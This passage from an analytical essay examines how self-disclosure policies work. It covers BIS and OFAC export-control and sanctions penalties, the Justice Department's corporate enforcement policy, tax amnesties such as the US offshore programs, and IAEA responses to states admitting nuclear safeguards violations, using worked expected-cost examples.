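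OFAC has rewarded disclosure in a similar way since 2008, when it first set the base penalty for disclosed violations at least 50% below that for similar undisclosed ones. In an ordinary case, the base penalty for a disclosed violation is half the value of the transaction, as *How OFAC Determines Base Penalty* explains. If the violation was not disclosed, the base penalty is an "applicable schedule amount", which rises in steps with the value of the transaction.

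Suppose a company sells $12,000 worth of equipment to a sanctioned customer. Under the *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines*, the schedule amount for transactions from $10,000 up to $25,000 is $25,000. If the company discloses the sale, its base penalty is $6,000. The size of the discount depends on where in its step a transaction falls:

| Transaction | Base penalty with disclosure | Base penalty without | Reduction |
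|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000, ordinary case | $1,000 | $10,000 | 90% |
| $12,000, ordinary case | $6,000 | $25,000 | 76% |
| $24,000, ordinary case | $12,000 | $25,000 | 52% |
| $12,000, egregious case | $188,850 | $377,700 | 50% |

The last row uses the maximum penalty that OFAC set in January 2025 for violations of the law behind most sanctions programs. It still applies because the government made no inflation adjustment for 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*.

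For the company with the $12,000 sale, the classification of the case matters much more than disclosure. Disclosure cuts the base penalty in an ordinary case to about a quarter of what it would otherwise be, but a finding that the case is egregious multiplies the base penalty for a disclosed violation by more than 30. If the company discloses but fails to convince OFAC that its violation was ordinary, it faces a base penalty of $188,850, compared with $25,000 if it stays silent, is caught and wins that argument.

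The State Department has no comparable formula. Its arms regulations treat disclosure as a possible mitigating factor and failure to report as an adverse one. They also require companies to report sales of arms to certain countries, including China, so a report of such a sale is not voluntary.

### How BIS began to penalize silence

BIS announced several changes to its disclosure policy between June 2022 and January 2024, and wrote them into its regulations in September 2024. One change created a fast track for minor violations, meaning those with no aggravating factors. Examples include a harmless filing error or records lost in a flood. A company can submit a short report and can combine a quarter's minor violations in one. BIS generally closes these cases within 60 days, with a warning letter or no action.

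For a significant violation, the company sends an initial notice and then has 180 days to submit a full account. If it meets the deadline, BIS treats the whole disclosure as made on the date of the notice. The notice works like an antitrust marker, except that there is no queue. BIS also no longer always requires companies to review the previous five years of transactions. Reid Whitten, a trade lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Disclosure Policy Changes Viewed as Helpful but Questions Remain*, thought the cost of such reviews had discouraged some companies from coming forward.

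In April 2023, BIS announced that it would treat a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor. Until then, a company that did not disclose only missed out on a reduced penalty. BIS argues that failing to disclose a violation can add to the harm, because the government might have been able to limit the damage to national security if it had known.

Suppose the full fine is 100, the fine after disclosure is 50 and the chance of detection is 40%. Staying silent costs the company 40 on average, which is less than 50, so it doesn't disclose. If BIS raises the fine by 50% for companies that deliberately stay silent, the average cost of silence rises to 60 and the company discloses. A larger discount could also lead the company to disclose, but it would make the violation cheaper. BIS has not specified how much it will add, though the total fine cannot exceed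 the legal maximum.

The extra penalty applies only to violations the company has uncovered, which may discourage it from looking. Suppose the same company thinks there is a 50% chance it has broken the rules. If it doesn't investigate, it expects to pay 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 = 20. If it investigates and discloses what it finds, it expects to pay 0.5 × 50 = 25, plus the cost of the investigation. Under the old policy, it could have investigated, stopped any illegal sales it found, and kept quiet, with an expected fine of 20. BIS tries to prevent companies from avoiding investigations by also counting willful blindness and a poor compliance program against them, but this works only if BIS can distinguish a company that chose not to look from one that had no reason to.

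BIS also began to give companies credit for reporting others. If a tip leads to enforcement action, BIS will count it in the company's favor in any later case against that company, even an unrelated one, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exporters Under Increasing Pressure to Disclose Violations*. A company that obeys the rules already has a reason to report a competitor that is winning sales by breaking them. The credit strengthens that reason only if the company expects to need leniency later.

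### The Justice Department's offer not to prosecute

A disclosure to BIS or OFAC does not protect a company from criminal charges. On March 10, 2026, the Justice Department replaced its divisions' separate disclosure policies with a department-wide policy that covers corporate crime other than antitrust. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026), the Department will decline to prosecute a company that promptly reports misconduct the Department didn't know about, cooperates fully and corrects the problem. The company must not already have had a duty to report, and there must be no aggravating circumstances, such as a recent conviction.

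A company that acts in good faith but narrowly misses these conditions can get a non-prosecution agreement, under which it avoids charges if it follows agreed terms. Its fine is 50% to 75% below the bottom of the range in the federal sentencing guidelines. Companies that meet neither standard can have their fines reduced by at most 50%.

The Department's National Security Division, which handles export control and sanctions crimes, confirmed on March 30 that the policy applies to its cases. Under the Division's earlier, less generous policy, a company that disclosed, cooperated and corrected the problem could normally expect a non-prosecution agreement without a fine, according to Steptoe's *DOJ Confirms New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies To Export Control* (2026). Under the new policy, such a company can expect the Division to decline to prosecute.

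Bosch was the first company to benefit in a national security case. Between September 2020 and September 2024, two of its subsidiaries sold sensors and software worth $72.4 million to the Chinese company Huawei and its affiliates, which were on the Entity List. Other companies had pointed out several times that the foreign direct product rule might apply. Crowell & Moring also report that when internal guidance on the rule came up, a managing director told a manager to "make sure that answers here are controlled by you". Prosecutors nevertheless found no aggravating circumstances. They declined to prosecute in June 2026, according to the Justice Department's *National Security Division Announces First Declination Under the Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*.

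Bosch still had to give up $11.4 million in profits and pay BIS a $36.2 million fine, although the government credited part of the forfeited profits toward the fine. In total, Bosch paid more than three times what it had earned from the sales.

The first non-prosecution agreement for a near miss followed in October 2026. It concerned the American company Extreme Networks, whose Russian subsidiary had supplied networking equipment and services to a maker of anti-aircraft missile systems. Employees in Russia had hidden the customer's identity from the company's compliance staff. According to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First "Near-Miss" Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026), the company investigated after receiving a whistleblower's report in April 2022. It was looking into further allegations when a journalist contacted it that October, and it disclosed the matter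 only days before the journalist's article appeared.

The Justice Department decided that this was too late for a full release, but gave the company credit for investigating in good faith. Extreme Networks paid about $976,000 to the Justice Department and another $1.5 million to OFAC, for sales of less than $500,000. As under the antitrust rule on prompt reporting, companies that wait until they know everything risk disclosing too late. Under the general policy, a company can still qualify for leniency if a whistleblower reports both internally and to the Department, but it has to disclose as soon as reasonably practicable and within 120 days of the internal report.

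Neither agreement protects individuals from prosecution. Antitrust leniency can give executives a personal reason to want their company to confess, but the general policy gives those who took part in a violation a reason to oppose confessing. In the policy's announcement, *Department of Justice Releases First-Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy for All Criminal Cases*, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche presented corporate disclosure as a way to hold individual wrongdoers accountable. The threat of prosecution may deter employees from breaking the rules, but could also mean that fewer violations reach the people in a company who would report them.

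### Have the new policies brought more disclosures?

BIS received 80% more disclosures of serious violations in fiscal year 2023 than in the year before, according to Matthew Axelrod, then its head of enforcement. The total number of disclosures seems to have changed little, at least at first. Axelrod wrote in the April 2023 memo, reproduced by the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, that there had been no material change since June 2022.

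BIS (2024) later reported a smaller increase. In the twelve months after it announced its new policies, significant disclosures were nearly 30% higher than in the twelve months before, and industry tips that produced useful leads were nearly 20% higher. The two counts don't contradict each other, because they cover different periods. If disclosures had begun to rise before the second count's starting point, for example, that count would show a smaller increase.

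Part of the 80% increase could come from a change in how disclosures are classified. Suppose BIS receives 300 disclosures a year. If companies and officials classify 50 as serious one year and 90 the next, the number of serious disclosures rises by 80%, even if companies report the same kinds of violations in both years. BIS had only recently started to sort disclosures into two groups, and it tells companies that are unsure to use the procedure for significant violations.

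There may also have been more violations to disclose. In 2022 the United States imposed sweeping controls on exports to Russia, and that October it restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. New and complicated rules lead to new mistakes, and these would have been more serious because the rules dealt with urgent threats.

The penalty for staying silent could explain only part of the increase, because it began more than halfway through the fiscal year. It also began in the same month that the disk drive maker Seagate received a record $300 million fine. Don Pearce, a former BIS enforcement agent, told Export Compliance Daily that the 80% rise reflected companies' lower tolerance for risk. Either the penalty or the fine could have contributed to that, since both made silence riskier. Pearce also did not know of many large organizations that risked staying silent,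 which suggests that many would have disclosed under the old rules too.

BIS's figures compare one year with another and have no control group. OFAC could serve as one, because its penalty formula changed only for inflation during these years. Sanctions on Russia also gave companies more violations to disclose to OFAC. If serious disclosures rose much faster at BIS, its new policies would be a more likely cause, though researchers would still need to account for the chip controls, which affected only BIS. They would also need to check whether the additional disclosures concerned violations that BIS would otherwise have missed.

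### What the semiconductor cases reveal

Lawyers who advise companies on disclosure often compare individual cases. *Should We Voluntarily Self-Disclose?* (Long, 2026) compares fines of $500,000 and $1 million for two companies that disclosed with a fine of $252.5 million for one that didn't. There are similar contrasts in the chip trade. GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, disclosed 74 shipments to a Chinese company on the Entity List and paid $500,000. Seagate paid $300 million for selling disk drives to Huawei. Paul, Weiss' *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate for Export Control Violations* describes this as the largest standalone administrative penalty in BIS history. Cadence, which makes chip design software, paid $140 million in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in illicit sales*.

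Suppose that neither Seagate nor Cadence came forward on its own. The contrast would still reflect the size of the sales as much as the value of disclosure. Relative to the sales, the penalties look quite different:

| Company | Disclosed | Value of the sales | Civil penalty | Penalty as share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries | Yes | $17.1 million | $0.5 million | 3% |
| Integra Technologies | Yes | $6.67 million | $3.3 million | 49% |
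| Bosch | Yes | $72.4 million | $36.2 million | 50% |
| Exyte | Yes | $2.8 million | $1.5 million | 54% |
| Seagate | Assumed no | About $1.1 billion | $300 million | 27% |

Measured this way, Seagate paid less than three of the four companies that disclosed. But the cases differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that disclosure is harmful. Integra's transistors went to Russia during the war in Ukraine, and when BIS fined Seagate, it still capped penalties in ordinary cases. Cadence isn't in the table because its $140 million includes criminal penalties from a guilty plea.

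The Exyte case worries lawyers most. The German company builds semiconductor factories, and its Chinese subsidiary helped supply items such as flowmeters and pressure sensors to a chipmaker on the Entity List. All the items were in the least restricted category of goods, which companies can usually export without a license. The subsidiary knew who the customer was but did not realize that a license requirement applied to transfers within China. Exyte investigated and disclosed the transfers, but still paid a penalty of slightly more than half their value. Half is the highest base penalty for a non-egregious disclosed case, so BIS either considered the case egregious or gave more weight to aggravating factors than to mitigating ones.

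Even a careful comparison of published penalties would leave out the companies that disclosed and received only a warning letter, and those that stayed silent and were never caught. Suppose 100 companies each make an illegal sale worth 100 and disclose it. BIS sends 95 of them a warning letter and fines the other five 50 each, so disclosing costs 2.5 on average. Another 100 companies make the same sale and stay silent, and BIS fines those it catches 100 each. Staying silent costs more than disclosing if BIS catches ten of them, an average of 10, but less if it catches only two, an average of 2. In both cases, the published penalties would be 50 for companies that disclosed and 100 for those that didn't.

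The agencies' calculations are better evidence of what disclosure is worth to a company that would otherwise be caught. Holland & Knight (2026) report that BIS halved the penalty calculation for Bosch. Without disclosure, the base penalty could have been as high as $72.4 million in an ordinary case and about $145 million in an egregious one. The Justice Department said it withheld a full release from Extreme Networks because the disclosure was late. Neither case shows how likely the government would have been to find out if the company had said nothing.

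### Several agencies, several decisions

Lawyers complain that companies have to confess before they know what the benefit will be. K&L Gates' *US Government to Penalize Failures to Disclose Possible Export Control Violations* (2023) pointed out that BIS didn't define a "significant" violation when it announced the penalty for not disclosing one. The 2024 regulations helped by defining it as a violation that involves any aggravating factor, but some of those factors, such as potential harm to national security, are matters of judgment. The regulations also removed the fixed percentage reductions for certain mitigating factors, such as a first offense. BIS explained that these had led companies to expect reductions that aggravating factors could cancel out.

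Suppose a company considers its violation minor. The full fine is 100 and the chance of detection is 4%, so silence costs 4 on average. If BIS agrees, disclosure costs nothing. But if there is a 10% chance that BIS considers the violation significant and imposes half the fine, disclosure costs 5 on average and the company stays silent. If clearer rules reduced that chance to 5%, disclosure would cost 2.5 on average and the company would disclose the violation, even without a larger discount.

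The complaint has become weaker for minor violations. Whitten thinks BIS is consistent about which violations it treats as technical. Jonathan Poling, a former Justice Department lawyer who is more skeptical of the new policies, had seen BIS issue some warning letters within a week. For serious violations, penalties range from 3% to 54% of sales, so a company has little idea of what it will pay.

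Each agency also decides for itself whether to give credit for a disclosure. A company that reports a violation only to OFAC or BIS gets no credit from prosecutors, according to Baker McKenzie's *DOJ National Security Division Issues Guidance on Voluntary Self-Disclosures*. Cleary Gottlieb mentions exceptions, in specific circumstances, for some good-faith disclosures made outside the Justice Department. A company that isn't sure whether its employees acted willfully must therefore either alert prosecutors to what may be a civil matter or risk losing its protection against criminal charges. Poling had noticed BIS referring more cases to the Justice Department.

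Leniency from prosecutors doesn't bind the civil agencies either. *Rare Declinations by DOJ's National Security Division Demonstrate Potential Benefits* (Weitz, Egal and colleagues, 2025) describes a private equity firm that bought a company and then disclosed the company's illegal sales to Iran and Venezuela. The Justice Department declined to prosecute the firm and gave the acquired company a non-prosecution agreement, but OFAC still collected nearly $4 million. OFAC's penalty against Extreme Networks was larger than the total the company paid to the Justice Department.

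In practice, the agencies take account of each other's decisions. Holland & Knight reports that the Justice Department counted Bosch's BIS penalty as a reason not to prosecute. BIS's guidelines also allow a smaller civil penalty when a company is paying a large criminal one. But a company can't rely on this when deciding whether to confess, because the agencies make these decisions afterwards.

Penalties are also rising, according to *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Pending legislation could raise them further. In antitrust, higher fines encourage confessions because the first firm to report pays no fine, but a company that discloses to BIS may still have to pay half. If the full fine is 100 and the chance of detection is 20%, silence costs 20 on average, while disclosure costs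 50 if the company is certain to be fined. If the fine doubles, silence costs 40 and disclosure costs 100, so the advantage of staying silent grows from 30 to 60. Higher penalties would encourage such a company to disclose only if BIS also offered a larger discount, let more disclosers off with a warning, or got better at finding violations on its own. The threat of prosecution can make disclosure more attractive for willful violations, but many companies that misread a complicated rule have committed no crime.

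## What do one-time amnesties achieve?

Companies can report to BIS or OFAC at any time, so they can wait until discovery looks likely. A one-time amnesty is meant to end that waiting by setting a short deadline, usually just before stricter enforcement begins. The best evidence on amnesties comes from taxation, where governments have offered them for decades and can count the money that comes in.

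Tax specialists distinguish amnesties that forgive part of the tax itself from voluntary disclosure programs, which usually collect the tax but reduce penalties or interest. *Voluntary Disclosure Programs*, a guide for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) by Benedek, Grote and colleagues (2022), makes this distinction. Here, "amnesty" also includes disclosure programs that close after a few months.

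Leniency alone gives a tax evader little reason to confess. *Coming Clean on Your Taxes* (Beer and de Mooij, 2023) explains a point made by Malik and Schwab (1991), that people who preferred evading a tax to paying it will not volunteer to pay it later unless something has changed. Suppose someone owes 30 in tax and would pay 100, including the tax, if caught. With a 10% chance of detection, evasion costs 10 on average, so an amnesty that charges 40 is unattractive. If the chance rises to 60%, evasion costs 60 on average, and the same amnesty becomes the cheaper option.

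Germany had such a change in early 2010, when it acquired customer data from an employee of a bank in a tax haven. Voluntary disclosures rose sharply immediately afterwards, according to the World Economic Forum's *Do tax evaders really blow the whistle on themselves?* (2015). Germany already offered leniency under a permanent law, so the surge came from fear of detection.

### The American offshore programs

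The United States combined a new offer with a new threat. Bradley Birkenfeld, a former employee of the Swiss bank UBS, had revealed that the bank was helping Americans hide money from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). In July 2008 a federal judge allowed the IRS to demand information about UBS's American customers without naming them first. UBS paid $780 million in 2009 to settle the criminal case against it. The IRS had asked for details of 52,000 customers, and it received 4,450 names under a deal between the US and Swiss governments. Nobody disclosed how the governments chose those names, so no customer with a hidden account could be sure of being left out.

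Meanwhile, in March 2009, the IRS opened its first large offshore disclosure program. Participants avoided criminal prosecution. In return, they paid six years of unpaid tax with interest, a penalty of 20% of that tax, and an "offshore penalty" of 20% of the value of the hidden assets. They also had to identify the banks and advisers that had helped them, which could expose other evaders. People already under investigation could not take part.

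The program closed that October, but the IRS opened another in 2011 and an open-ended one in 2012:

| Program | Offshore penalty | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| March to October 2009 | 20% | About 15,000 |
| February to September 2011 | 25% | About 18,000 |
| January 2012 to September 2018 | 27.5%, later up to 50% | About 23,000 |

The IRS (2018) reported that by March 2018, more than 56,000 taxpayers had paid $11.1 billion in back taxes, interest and penalties. Only 600 came forward in 2017. A separate procedure, for people who might not have known about their obligations, had brought in another 65,000 taxpayers.

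The 2009 program's terms were not especially generous. In that program, which Langenmayr (2017) studied in *Voluntary disclosure of evaded taxes*, the median account held about $569,000. The median participant owed about $16,000 in tax and interest, and the median penalty was about $108,000. The ordinary civil penalty for willfully failing to report an account was at least half its balance for each violation. For a taxpayer at all three medians, joining cost about $124,000, while getting caught for a single violation would have cost about $300,000. Joining therefore saved money on average if the chance of getting caught was above 41%. With two violations the threshold was 21%, and the threat of prison lowered it further.

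### Who declared their accounts, and how

Most people who declared hidden accounts in 2009 did so outside the program. In *Taxing Hidden Wealth*, Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues (2020) estimate that US enforcement led about 50,000 people to disclose accounts worth about $100 billion. They used the reports that US taxpayers must file each year if their foreign accounts exceed $10,000 in total. About 40,000 US residents a year disclosed foreign accounts for the first time from 2005 to 2008, and about 90,000 did so in 2009.

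Of the additional 50,000, about 15,000 joined the program. The other 35,000 began to report their accounts without admitting wrongdoing, in what Johannesen and colleagues call "quiet disclosures." Most did not correct their account reports for earlier years. They avoided the penalties but risked prosecution if the IRS looked into their past.

Some of these people may have already been paying their taxes and learned about the reporting requirement only from the publicity. But the number of new reporters with accounts in tax havens tripled, while the number with accounts elsewhere rose by 65%. For the Cayman Islands, the number rose from about 300 to 4,500. Taxpayers living abroad, who have ordinary reasons to hold a foreign account, showed no similar jump. The new reporters outside the program also declared about 63% more income from capital in the following year, relative to people who had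 been reporting their accounts all along. Altogether, the disclosures added an estimated $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion a year in tax revenue, most of it from quiet disclosers.

People tended to pay for leniency through the program when the authorities seemed likely to discover their accounts, and to disclose quietly when discovery seemed less likely. About 45% of program participants had a Swiss account, compared with less than 10% of those whom enforcement had pushed into disclosing quietly. Cayman accounts, which American investigators were not targeting, made up about 10% of the quiet disclosures but almost none of those in the program.

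The study measures the combined effect of the program and the crackdown, so it can't show how many of the 15,000 participants would have disclosed quietly without the program. But it suggests that the threat of detection was enough for most of those who came forward. The program added admissions about earlier years and information about banks, which an authority needs to learn what happened as well as stop it. Even with both the program and the crackdown, the accounts disclosed in 2009 amounted to only about a tenth of the estimated offshore wealth of American households.

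### Did the offer increase evasion?

In Langenmayr's model, as in Feess and Walzl's, violators learn their true chance of detection only after the act, so the prospect of leniency can encourage evasion. For example, a taxpayer owes 30 and would pay 100 if caught. The chance of detection is 10%, but there is an even chance that a leak will raise it to 60%. Without leniency, evasion costs 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 60 = 35 on average, so the taxpayer pays the tax. If evaders can confess for 40 after a leak, the average cost falls to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 40 = 25, so the taxpayer evades.

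To test this, Langenmayr compared the deposits of US residents in offshore banking centers with those of a "synthetic" United States, a weighted average of Canada (77%), Austria (10%), Luxembourg (7%) and Sweden (6%) chosen to match American deposits and economic conditions before 2009. From early 2009, deposits fell for both, but less for the real United States. Langenmayr repeated the comparison for countries that had not introduced a program, and the American gap was unusually large. Langenmayr concluded that the program had increased evasion.

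Another possible explanation is that Americans moved hidden money out of Swiss banks to escape the crackdown. The banking centers in the data include the Cayman Islands, Jersey and Singapore, but not Switzerland, so these transfers would have raised the recorded deposits without any increase in tax evasion. Earlier work by Johannesen and Zucman found that evaders move money to other havens when one begins to cooperate. An account also stays in the data after its owner has declared it, and as much as half of the money may not belong to households. The theoretical argument is sound, but the American data are weak evidence of the size of the effect.

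Leniency can raise revenue even if it increases evasion, because confessions save tax offices so much work. Langenmayr surveyed German tax offices and received 18 answers. On average, the offices estimated that a disclosed case took six and a half days to assess. Langenmayr calculates from the answers that a case without a disclosure would take about 56 days, which would cost roughly €22,400 instead of €2,620. The saving was substantial compared with the €38,000 to €51,000 that a typical disclosure brought in. A few offices said that disclosures made more work for them, because they had to check the facts.

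The model depends on taxpayers knowing in advance that they can confess cheaply. Beer and de Mooij therefore compare a surprise amnesty with an expected one. In their model, detection becomes easier in the second of two periods, for example because countries begin to exchange bank data. If the amnesty is a surprise, nobody has evaded taxes because of it, and the government may raise the most revenue by charging little or no penalty, or even less than the original tax. If taxpayers expect the amnesty, some who would have paid their taxes evade them in the first period. The government may then do best to make an offer so unattractive that nobody accepts it. An expected amnesty is worthwhile only if evasion does harm beyond the lost revenue, such as making other people less willing to pay.

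### When people expect another amnesty

*Tax Amnesties* (Le Borgne and Baer, 2008) reviewed the theory and the experience of several countries and US states for the IMF. It concluded that successful amnesties were the exception, that costs often exceeded benefits, and that the best programs relied on better enforcement. According to Beer and de Mooij's summary, amnesties in US states had raised an average of 0.7% of the relevant tax. That figure overstates the gain because it leaves out administrative costs, lost penalties and any later increase in evasion. A second amnesty is also harder to keep a surprise, and the review was especially critical of repeated amnesties, which give honest taxpayers a reason to start evading.

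Governments repeat tax amnesties anyway. *Repeated Tax Amnesties* (Bagirgan, 2020) counts 130 in US states between 1982 and 2018. India held several between 1965 and 1993, and *Tax Amnesties in India* (Das Gupta and Mookherjee) found that only the 1975 amnesty seemed to have increased revenue.

Indonesia's history shows why waiting for the next amnesty can be sensible. The country announced amnesties in 1964, 1984 and 2008, and offered others in 2016 and 2022. Austaxpolicy described the 2016 amnesty as the most enticing yet, and by the usual measures it was very successful. *Tax amnesties in times of COVID* (Reyes-Tagle and Ospina, 2020) reports that people declared assets worth $367 billion, or 40% of GDP. But the government collected only $11 billion, about 3% of that, and did not investigate where the assets had come from. Reyes-Tagle and Ospina looked at this and four other amnesties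 with a reputation for success, and found that in most cases the effect on revenue faded and compliance did not improve in later years.

Suppose an amnesty charges a flat 40 for all past evasion. An evader who accepts must also start paying taxes, which will come to 15 over the next five years, so confessing costs 55, ignoring later taxes. An evader who stays silent has a 60% chance of eventually paying 100. If this is the last amnesty, silence costs 60 on average, so the evader confesses. But if the government is certain to repeat the offer in five years, and the chance of being caught before then is only 10%, waiting costs an average of 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 40 = 46. The evader does better to wait whenever another amnesty seems more than about 36% likely.

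A government that can't rule out another amnesty can at least make the next one more expensive. If the next one charges 50, waiting costs 55, the same as confessing now. The IRS did something like this by raising its offshore penalty from 20% to 25% and then 27.5%. For the median account in the 2009 program, waiting until 2011 would have added about $28,000 to the penalty. Even so, more people came forward in 2011 than in 2009. Some may have waited for a second chance, and others may have become worried only after the first program closed. The totals don't show how many people were in each group.

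### Making the last chance believable

A government's promise not to repeat an amnesty is hard to believe, because once the offer closes, the people who ignored it still owe money, and a government short of revenue has the same reason to make a deal with them as before. Benedek and colleagues think it is so difficult to commit to a single amnesty that the only consistently credible policy is to have none. Stella's *An Economic Analysis of Tax Amnesties* (1989) similarly concluded that a permanently lower penalty for people who confess may be right, but that short amnesties are unlikely to raise much money relative to the harm they may do to future compliance.

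Threats of tougher enforcement have the same weakness, because a tax authority that wants confessions has an incentive to exaggerate what it will do later. The threat is more believable when the means of detection already exist or the law sets a date for them. The UBS case showed Americans that Swiss secrecy could fail, and in 2010 Congress passed a law that led foreign banks to report American customers' accounts starting in 2015. New Zealand designed amnesties for industries in which evasion was common. After each amnesty, its tax authority, Inland Revenue, was to audit the industry more heavily and apply the full penalties to anyone it caught.

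A lasting improvement in detection also makes it easier to believe that an amnesty will be the last. Beer and de Mooij suggest that a government may be able to commit to a single offer if it makes that offer in response to a one-time change, such as the start of automatic data exchange. Once the new system works, the government has less to gain from another amnesty. The IRS cited better third-party reporting when it closed its program in 2018, although it kept other routes open for correcting past violations. The same reasoning could apply to an amnesty offered when a treaty enters into force, if inspections begin at the same time.

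Governments are usually advised to step up enforcement alongside an amnesty, but Beer and de Mooij disagree. In their model, generous terms bring in so many evaders that searching for the rest is less worthwhile, so the government should use part of the improvement in detection to spend less on the search. This may be right for a government that cares only about revenue and will never need another confession. But evaders who expect a weaker search have less reason to accept the offer, and a government that doesn't carry out its threat will find it harder to make a credible one later.

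Reyes-Tagle and Ospina recommend that an amnesty normally last no more than eight to ten weeks, so that nobody mistakes it for a permanent part of the tax system. But Benedek and colleagues want it to last long enough for the tax authority to approve some applications before the deadline, so that hesitant evaders can see that the authority keeps its word. They also recommend treating failure to use the amnesty as an aggravating factor if the authority later catches the evader, much as BIS does with companies that deliberately stay silent.

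## How have states that admitted treaty violations been treated?

A state that breaks an arms control or environmental treaty rarely faces a fixed penalty, because no international body can collect a fine from a government by force, as a tax authority can from an evader. Other governments decide case by case how to respond. They might formally declare that the state has violated the treaty, suspend some of its rights, withdraw aid, or ask the United Nations Security Council to impose sanctions.

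The best-documented admissions concern nuclear technology. Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. They must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sends inspectors to check, a process known as safeguards. *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (Findlay, 2015) counts eight states that IAEA officials had reported for safeguards violations. Some had at least partly come forward themselves, while inspectors, intelligence agencies or political opponents had exposed others.

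### What replaces a fine

IAEA inspectors report a violation to the Director General, who informs the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. If the Board finds the state in "non-compliance", the IAEA's founding Statute says it "shall" report this to the Security Council. If the state doesn't correct the violation within a reasonable time, the Board can also cut off technical assistance and ask for equipment back, and the state can lose its membership rights. Heavier penalties have to come from the Council. It can order trade restrictions, travel bans and asset freezes, or authorize military action (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024).

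Every step depends on a political decision. The IAEA's members have never agreed on a definition of non-compliance, and the NPT has no procedure for dealing with it. In 2003 the IAEA's lawyers concluded that the Board could choose whether to report a finding to the Security Council, even though the IAEA Statute uses the word "shall". Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto sanctions. After the Board found North Korea in non-compliance in 1993, the Council took more than a month to adopt a resolution. Because China objected, the resolution called upon North Korea to comply rather than demanding it. A government considering a violation therefore has little idea what F, the full penalty, will be.

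Penalties differ under other treaties. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) suspended some of Syria's rights after Syria used chemical weapons and failed to cooperate with inspections. In a treaty between two countries, one side can respond to a violation by withholding its own cooperation. When Russia stopped allowing inspections under the New START treaty on nuclear arsenals, the United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors.

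States have a standing duty under the NPT to declare their nuclear material, so a confession is a late declaration and hardly ever voluntary in the strict sense. It can still be useful to ask whether a government came forward before inspectors discovered the violation and, if so, how close they were to discovering it.

### Romania and South Korea

In 1992 Romania's new government told the IAEA that the country had secretly separated 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985, under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu. Inspectors confirmed it. The IAEA's Board thanked the government, noted the non-compliance of "the former regime", and had the matter reported to the Security Council for information, and Romania received no penalty. Mohamed ElBaradei, an IAEA official who later became Director General, thought the new government wanted to discredit Ceaușescu further, in which case it would have welcomed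 an official finding. Like the new owner of a polluting factory, for whom the US Environmental Protection Agency has special terms, the government could admit the violations without taking the blame.

On August 23, 2004, South Korea's government told the IAEA that scientists at a state research institute had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. Enrichment makes uranium usable as reactor fuel or, at high levels, in weapons. The experiments produced only 200 milligrams, enriched to an average of about 10% and a maximum of 77%. The government said it had not authorized the work and had discovered it only in June 2004.

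The chronology in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) makes the disclosure look less voluntary. Inspectors found traces of plutonium at a research reactor in Seoul in 1997. When the IAEA asked about them in 1999, South Korea did not admit to separating any. New samples confirmed the finding in October 2003, and in March 2004 South Korea acknowledged a plutonium experiment from 1982. It had refused two IAEA requests to visit its laser research center, in December 2002 and April 2003. Inspectors visited the center in March 2004 but could not take environmental samples.

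By then, a new agreement called an Additional Protocol had come into force, which required South Korea to declare more and gave inspectors more access. The August confession was part of South Korea's first declaration under this agreement, but the declaration was incomplete. The IAEA's own checks revealed some of the uranium processing, and South Korea described another enrichment experiment only after the IAEA asked about it, based on published information. Under the American sanctions rules, the admission about plutonium would not have counted as voluntary, because inspectors already had the evidence. The admission about the laser experiments is harder to classify, but the chance of detection had clearly risen.

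The Board was lenient anyway. It made no finding of non-compliance and did not report the case to the Security Council. In the conclusion that the IAEA (2004) published that November, the Board's chair called the failure to report the experiments a "serious concern", but noted that the quantities were small, that nothing suggested the experiments had continued, and that South Korea was cooperating. According to ElBaradei, the embarrassed South Korean government fired staff and set up a new oversight body.

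South Korea also had US support. In September, before the IAEA had finished investigating, a US spokesperson said that Washington did not view the experiments as "nuclear weapons activities". At the time, the United States was pressing for Iran's referral to the Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Probes Seoul's Nuclear Program*. South Korea lobbied hard in Washington, and the US ambassador told the Board that the violation was not worth reporting. But John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, suggested that sending the case to the Council could show that South Korea wasn't seeking weapons. Some suspected that Bolton wanted a precedent to use against Iran.

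Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department at the time, believes that politics played a dominant role. He points out in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009) that South Korea was then taking part in talks on North Korea's nuclear program, so a referral would have been embarrassing.

### Egypt avoided a finding without confessing first

Egypt received much the same treatment as South Korea, although IAEA staff had discovered its violations by reading scientific publications. When they raised the matter in September 2004, Egypt let inspectors in and corrected its declarations. It had not declared 67 kilograms of an imported uranium compound, fuel rods containing uranium enriched to 10%, or experiments that continued until 2003. The Director General called the repeated failures "a matter of concern". The Board again made no finding and did not report the case to the Council.

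Egypt said it had misunderstood its obligations. ElBaradei, who was Egyptian, attributed the problem to sloppiness and poor oversight. Goldschmidt considers Egypt's explanation a weak excuse, but acknowledges that there was no sign of military involvement or a systematic effort to hide the work.

Governments in this position still seem to worry about exposure. A few years later, inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium in Egypt, and an IAEA official mentioned this at a conference. Egypt's ambassador sent a letter accusing the agency of incompetence or ill intent. ElBaradei threatened to give the Board a detailed account of the incompetence the IAEA had found in Egypt, and Egypt sent a conciliatory letter within days.

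### Libya gave up a weapons program

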